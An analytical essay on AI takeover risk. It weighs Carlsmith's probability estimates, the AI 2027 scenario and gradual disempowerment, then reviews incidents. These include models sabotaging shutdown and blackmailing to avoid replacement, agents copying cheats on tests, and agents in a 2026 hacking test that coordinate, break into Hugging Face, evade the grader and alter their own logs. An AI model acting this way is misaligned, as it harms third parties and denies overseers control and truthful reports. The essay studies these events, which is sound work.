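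Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that there may be only one chance to get alignment right. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. But developers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar belief among those who fear extinction, that once someone activates an unaligned superintelligence, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals.

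People wouldn't get a second try at controlling AI after a successful takeover, but how much practice they get beforehand depends on how abruptly AI improves. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, some will probably try to gain power and fail, and people can learn from those attempts. A fast intelligence explosion could skip that stage.

Gradual progress helps less if systems hide their goals. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release because openly seeking power wasn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. Until that changed, the system would look safe in every test.

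### Reasons for optimism

Optimists at the leading AI companies differ from the pessimists mainly in expecting someone to solve alignment in time, as Amadori and colleagues find.

One reason for optimism is that language models learn human norms from human writing. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad concludes that developers needn't write out every exception to an instruction, because the model has already learned about competing aims such as preventing suffering.

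This is a good answer to stories about machines that take instructions absurdly literally. It is a weaker answer to the worry about goals, because a system can understand what people value without acting on it, like the chess program that understands "good" and keeps losing. A model's statements about what it would do are also poor evidence of what it will do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although a model of their kind can easily explain why hacking is wrong.

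Pretraining on human writing may give a model more than knowledge, though, because it teaches the model to reproduce how people behave and justify themselves. Developers therefore start with something humanlike rather than a mind picked at random from all possible minds. Later training for success at tasks could make the model less humanlike.

Optimists also expect alignment to improve through trial and error. Carlsmith thinks early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and better safety methods. Societies have restricted or avoided technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning. Even if AI systems did serious harm by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, people might still be able to correct them.

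Trial and error would work less well if capabilities rose faster than people could respond. It would also work less well if safer systems were more expensive or less capable, because cautious developers would then be at a disadvantage. People might also fix visible failures without fixing their cause. The case for trial and error is therefore strongest when progress is gradual and failures are easy to see.

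The third hope is that AI can help align AI. Narrow systems without long-term goals could monitor more capable ones, look for flaws in their work and strengthen computer security. Enormous numbers of automated researchers could also study alignment. People would then need to align only the first of these researchers, which would help align their successors.

Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of aligning the next one. If the chances are independent and mistakes are permanent, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 60%. In reality, a method that works several times is more likely to work again, and later systems may catch earlier mistakes. But people still have to judge whether the AI's alignment research is any good, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for this kind of work. Systems that share a flaw may also fail to report it in one another, or may cooperate against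 the people overseeing them.

None of these replies shows that alignment will succeed, but together they make Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty hard to justify. Whether the replies hold depends on how AI systems learn and how quickly they improve, and both are still uncertain.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith tried to quantify the whole argument by splitting it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimating how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true. He considers systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

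| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
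| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's future potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, is sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

| Change to the original estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| First five premises each 10 percentage points lower | 1.8% |
| No change | 5.1% |
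| First two premises certain | 9.9% |
| Third premise raised from 40% to 80% | 10% |
| First five premises each 10 percentage points higher | 12% |

People can reasonably disagree by more than 10 points about any of the first five premises, but shifting all five together by 10 points changes the answer nearly sevenfold. Someone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 already establish the first two premises would double Carlsmith's figure without becoming any more pessimistic about alignment. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

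Yudkowsky has criticised arguments of this form as the "multiple stage fallacy". People seldom give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%. Assigning 95% to each of Carlsmith's six premises would give 74%. To reach Yudkowsky's own estimate of more than 95%, the six would have to average over 99%.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose two premises each have a 40% chance of being true, and each is true if and only if alignment turns out to be hard. The chance that both are true is then 40%, but someone who treated them as independent would calculate 16%. Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake in principle, because he estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. But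 it is difficult to picture a world where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and then judge how well that world would cope.

As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

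Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He would lean lower because he suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and because he worries that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

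## How an AI system could gain power, suddenly or by delegation

An AI system with bad goals is dangerous only if it can act on them. A program in a data centre owns nothing, has no body and stops when somebody turns off the electricity. Writers on AI risk describe two ways such a system could still end up with more power than people. It could seize power against their wishes, or people could give it power one decision at a time, each for a sensible reason.

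### What a takeover would need

Accounts of a sudden takeover usually begin with the number and speed of AI copies. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. By September 2027 in the story, the leading AI company runs 300,000 copies of its best system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, so together they do as much thinking as 15 million people working nonstop.

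A workforce like that could use one kind of power to get others. Hacking would give it access to other people's computers, where it could run more copies of itself, and to their money and secrets. Money would let it buy more computing power and hire people to do physical work, and those people wouldn't need to know that their employer was an AI. It might persuade or blackmail people it couldn't hire.

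An AI system trying to seize power would also have serious weaknesses. Its chips and electricity would belong to someone else, and a failed attempt would reveal its intentions. A system that planned well might therefore avoid an open fight until it had its own supply of chips, electricity and labour. The easiest way to get these would be to have people provide them.

### The race ending of AI 2027

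That is roughly what happens in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's system Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain trained it by rewarding success at hard tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 came to pursue research and influence instead of following its instructions.

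Researchers become suspicious when random noise makes copies of Agent-4 better at some alignment work, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

| Date in the story | What happens | What has to go right for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | The evidence stays inconclusive, and fear of DeepCent outweighs it |
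| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals | It solves the alignment problem that people couldn't, and they fail to understand its research |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 wins more autonomy and advises senior officials | The older AIs that monitor it are too weak to catch it or collude with it |
| 2028 | The US and China bring their AIs into their armed forces and new factories | Both armies accept taking people out of decisions within months |
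| End of 2028 | The factories make a million robots a month | Machines and materials arrive on time, and the designs work |
| 2029 | The two countries' AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, as part of a peace deal | The AIs keep their secret bargain, and human inspectors miss it |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | The attack works nearly everywhere, and robots can run the economy alone |

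People could have stopped the AI at several of these points. Two changed votes would have reversed the committee's decision. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps working through the existing political system. In the scenario, that month is probably the last in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

AI 2027 argues that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe.

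The industrial steps are harder to accept. AI 2027 forecasts that the robot economy will double in about a year or less, partly because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But if output doubled every year from a million robots a month, the factories would have built only about 30 million by mid-2030, or about one for every 250 people. In the story, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by then. Growth would have to be much faster to reach that point, in a part of the economy where mistakes are slow to fix.

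This particular story is unlikely because it depends on so many conditions, and its authors say they aren't particularly attached to it. The conditions aren't independent, though, since a system that can fool its monitors in 2027 can probably fool inspectors in 2029.

The outcome might be different with several leading companies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. A rival's AI might expose a dangerous system, but it might also prefer to make a deal with it. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing and bargains with it.

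Despite the violent ending, most of the scenario is about delegation. Until 2030 the AI gets nearly everything it needs by permission.

### How the authors have revised the dates

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025 and had moved to about 2030 by November, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

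The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group estimated that real progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

METR's report on Anthropic caused the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, compared with August 2027 in the scenario. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before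 2028.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on one disputed report. If AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli calculates, the estimate falls below 1.5, from 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, which is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to distrust the model. The revisions concern only how soon AI could do the research, not whether armies and factories would follow on the scenario's schedule.

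### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how AI could gain power gradually, without a plot or an AI that wants power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. AI could remove that dependence, and people's votes and choices might then count for less.

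In the economy, companies would hand decisions to AI mainly because of competition. Suppose a supermarket chain makes a profit of 3% on its sales. A rival replaces its managers and buyers with AI, saves 5% and cuts its prices by 4%. If the first chain matches those prices and keeps its staff, it loses money. Its directors may prefer human judgement, but they can't afford it for long. As wages shrink across the economy, workers account for a smaller share of spending, and companies have less reason to produce what workers need.

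Culture similarly depends on people. People have always had to invent and repeat stories, beliefs and customs, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them had trouble lasting. If AI systems write most of what people read and act as companions to many of them, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that produce them, even if those ideas make people's lives worse.

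States need workers to tax, officials to carry out decisions and soldiers who will obey. A general strike can paralyse a government, and a dictator can fall when the army refuses to shoot. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing and paperwork, citizens could still vote, but a government could ignore the result with less risk of being brought down.

Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in others. Voters might want to tax AI profits and share the money, for example, but the companies would have more to spend on lobbying, and AI systems would shape what voters heard. Kulveit and co-authors think all this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that, because there is no single culprit or defining event, much of the protection has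 to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

People can have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they own property and vote, and governments are careful not to offend them. If AI made everyone's savings grow enormously and managed them faithfully, people might live as wealthy owners. But owners depend on the state to protect their property, and most people own very little. The likelier result may be rule by a small group of owners, which would be terrible for everyone else but isn't a loss of human control.

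A second objection is that loyal AI assistants would warn people about what was happening and help them organise. That would help, but knowing about a problem isn't always enough to solve it. Fishing crews can all know they are overfishing and still continue, because a crew that stops alone only leaves more fish for the others. Crews do sometimes agree on quotas, so this kind of problem can be solved.

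*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This is doubtful, because people who lose their jobs to AI will still have votes for a while. American voters have already turned against data centres, though most of them have not lost anything yet. For a gradual scenario to happen, people would have to lose influence faster than they become alarmed.

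The argument is strongest for companies in competitive markets and weaker for states, where people can make rules that bind every competitor at once. Oil wealth could have freed Norway's government from depending on taxpayers, but Norway was already a stable democracy and remained one. Other institutions' time to adapt would depend largely on how fast AI spreads.

### AI as normal technology

The fullest statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also expect people to stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

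Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability, which is how well a system does tasks, and power, which is the ability to change the world. A chess program far better than any human has no power beyond the board, while a mediocre official who can sign orders may have a great deal. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, and they concentrate on controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capability from turning into power. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system gains real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes how the essay divides the path to loss of control into separate steps.

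They also object to comparing AI with an unaided person, because human abilities have always depended on tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines superintelligent machines facing people armed with today's technology, but it assumes that the AI tools serve the people using them. In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from the excellent AI advisers that people rely on.

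Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, go further and say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. That is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's agents breaking into another company during a test ten months later. But their claim about power doesn't depend on control being easy, because a hospital or an air force can refuse to connect a system that it can't control.

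### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can leave people as far behind as it has in chess. They made two testable predictions. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. The other is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

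Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skilled forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, which remains because the available information doesn't settle what will happen. Alexander replied that there is no reason to think evolution took humans to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant humans with training, better data and tools, all of which improve forecasts, rather than biological ability alone.

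Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* finds that the best human forecasters are still slightly ahead of AI and predicts parity in about six months. In the latest Metaculus Cup it covers, a tournament of about fifty questions, people came first and second and an AI built by Preseen came third. Fifty questions are too few to separate nearly equal forecasters, because two equally good ones would split them 30–20 or more unevenly about a fifth of the time.

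Merely matching the best human forecasters wouldn't refute the prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a better test, which is whether AI keeps improving beyond that point. If the best forecasters are already near the limit, AI will level off at or slightly above their level, and otherwise it will keep improving. The answer should be clear within a year or two.

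The comparison with people who use AI is harder to test, because a team can always match the AI by copying its forecast, so the test has to measure whether the people improve on it. In chess, human-computer teams beat computers alone for some years, but eventually the humans no longer improved the computer's play. *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess to warn that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may also become less true over time, and claims that evidence has already overturned their predictions or soon will.

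In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors published the most relevant experiment on persuasion. People earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, succeeded more often than people who were paid to persuade, even when following its advice cost the quiz-takers money.

That counts against the second prediction, but only at low stakes. The quiz-takers risked a small bonus on a trivia question, which is far less than handing over an army. They also didn't know that the advice was bad for them, though a deceptive AI wouldn't tell a general that its advice was bad either. The argument in *AI 2027* needs only ordinary lobbying, so it would hold even if AI never became much more persuasive than a skilled human, since one system could still advise every senior official at once.

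### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Companies first have to develop the capability and then turn it into useful products. People have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to adapt to them. Each stage can only move so fast, and better AI doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. For example, air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

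They add that technical progress has been easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its social ones mostly wrong. Kokotajlo conceded this to one of them on a podcast. This record is a good reason to trust the first half of *AI 2027* more than the second.

Spending on AI, however, has grown at least as fast as *AI 2027* projected. The scenario gave OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for all of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and recent growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of that year.

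Revenue shows what customers pay for, but not which decisions they have handed over to AI. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) argues that people are fitting generative AI into their lives in very ordinary, even boring, ways. Adoption also stays slow where errors have serious consequences, which even *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people still resist self-driving cars, although the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some places ban AI legal advice.

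Slow adoption gives little protection inside an AI company. Its engineers use new systems first, sometimes months before the public, and no regulator has to approve an experiment. The first three steps of the race ending need only OpenBrain and a few officials. Slow adoption would matter much more from 2028, when the AI needs armies and factories. It would matter less if each government believed its rival had already removed the obstacles to adoption. In the story, both AIs encourage that belief.

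### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed recursive self-improvement in 2025. They argued in their guide that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it.

By July 2026, Narayanan had qualified the claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", and thinks nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

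In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace for society. They want alignment to be one of many defences, and they want much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

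Their first results give their view some support. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers within about a year. If that forecast is right, agents should soon start passing tests like this one.

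## What AI systems have done so far and what it shows about control

There is now direct evidence about how hard AI is to control. In tests that researchers devised in 2025, models sabotaged their own shutdown or blackmailed people who planned to replace them. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers without anyone telling them to.

Much of what investigators know about why the agents acted as they did comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This reasoning often helps explain the behaviour, but it can leave out what caused it.

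### The tests of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave AI models a series of short maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In a version where they also told the models to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting. The Palisade researchers then tried clearer instructions on more models, and some still sabotaged the shutdown. Confusion probably explains many of the failures, but people need an off switch that works even when their other instructions are badly worded.

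In the best-known test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 read the email of a simulated company. The emails suggested that the company was about to shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. In one run, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct appeared in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios, and that other developers' models behaved similarly.

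The obvious criticism is that the test steered the model toward blackmail. It put all the useful facts in one inbox and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute and his co-authors compared this kind of research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. These are good reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast of how often Claude would blackmail people at work, but the test does show that the model's training hadn't ruled blackmail out.

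Anthropic later blamed Claude's blackmail threats on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the model was acting out a familiar story more than working out what would serve its goals, so the test is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, though the blackmail would harm its victim just as much.

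Unstaged incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour but still includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run groups of agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether misbehaviour spreads in such groups. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the design and planned analysis of each one beforehand.

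Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Once it contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

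Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if the system had not yet accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

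Agents probably cheat both because they take the label as permission and because the record shows them a method that works. Permission can be enough without an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

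Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The effect did not always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The agents seem to have responded to their immediate context without acquiring a new goal.

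Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. But cheating spread in much the same way at the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones and learned from them, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

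### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began as a routine test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in July 2026 on computers it believed it had isolated from the internet, and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible.

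Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

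Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic grader would check how they obtained the flags. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

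The agents organised themselves. One coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the rest useful information. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat.

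At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% altered them, though the only changes METR found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents were usually trying to fool the grader and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, but testing resumed two days later, after repairs. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

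METR's investigation had limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and agreed the questions with the company. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The team had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they gave a misleading account. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

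### Other cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it, while repeatedly questioning in its chain of thought whether this was ethical. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

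Anthropic published a similar report that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, or got around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

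Anthropic had already disclosed worse incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

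A test by the UK AI Security Institute produced a far higher rate. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas only about 2% of the transcripts in Anthropic's search showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look. The rate of four cases in 481 million is therefore weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has both the means and a reason to break the rules.

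### Goals, persistence or negligence

Mowshowitz sees early forms of instrumental convergence in problems that OpenAI disclosed, in which models get around instructions and restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task. If he is right, more capable models will gain access and evade oversight more skilfully, and people will catch them less often. The Hugging Face attack fits his view well, because the agents had very different tasks but sought the same things: passwords, internet access, control of the computers around them and information about the grader.

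A milder reading is that the agents were too persistent. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and more time to reason could be more likely to use the message board. Anthropic says that in its four incidents Claude never stopped working on the assigned exercise, never tried to hide what it had done, and sometimes tried to end the task. AI News reported that earlier monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts but none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

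If persistence is the problem, clear limits and rewards for stopping should greatly reduce it. OpenAI has some evidence for this from a test built after the incident, in which models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and tools. The problem would still get worse in more capable models if developers kept rewarding success however the models achieved it, since those models could keep going for longer and find more ways around an obstacle.

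An agent that seeks power only to finish its task fits both of these readings. An agent that kept pursuing power after its task was over, or in secret from its operators over a long period, would distinguish the two, but none of the incidents clearly shows this. The agents that sacrificed their own scores also don't look like systems determined to survive.

Other critics mainly blame the companies. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the behaviour to careless training and gives the earlier example of GPT-4o, which flattered users because OpenAI had trained it on their thumbs-up ratings. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automatic graders rewarded successful cheating. OpenAI's own review supports his view. In one training task, an agent received a reward for copying a hidden reference answer, and cheating became more common over the training runs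 that led to the model behind most of the attack.

On this view, more capable models needn't cause worse incidents if companies train and contain them properly. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its earlier monitoring focused on coding agents used by staff rather than on research tests. After a separate incident involving a wiki, OpenAI also conceded that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

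Negligence explains why the agents got so far, but not why hundreds of them continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. Claude behaved similarly, which also makes it hard to blame one company's mistakes. Peer influence is part of the explanation, though perhaps a smaller part than Vaid's results suggest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

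The best explanation of what has happened so far is that AI systems were too persistent in pursuing their tasks, a tendency strengthened by training that rewarded cheating. This is only partly reassuring, because a much more capable system could do serious damage without hidden ambitions if it treated every restriction as an obstacle to its task. Better containment would also have to keep up with models that are quickly getting better at breaking out.

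### Whether newer models behave better

Newer models do better on some of the old tests. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, and according to Gulf News, the company claims that newer models no longer show the behaviour at all. But a developer can train a model to pass a well-known test without removing the tendency that the test exposed. Anthropic's later case studies involve different failures, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

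Vaid's study compares models more directly. The table shows how often agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in their team's record. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the two GPT-5.6 models from 2026.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Of the two newer models, one copied cheats less often than GPT-4.1 and the other more often. Claude Opus 5.5 did best by far. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that a capable model can resist this kind of pressure, but the result may not hold for other Claude models or settings. In another study Vaid cites, by Hu and co-authors, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

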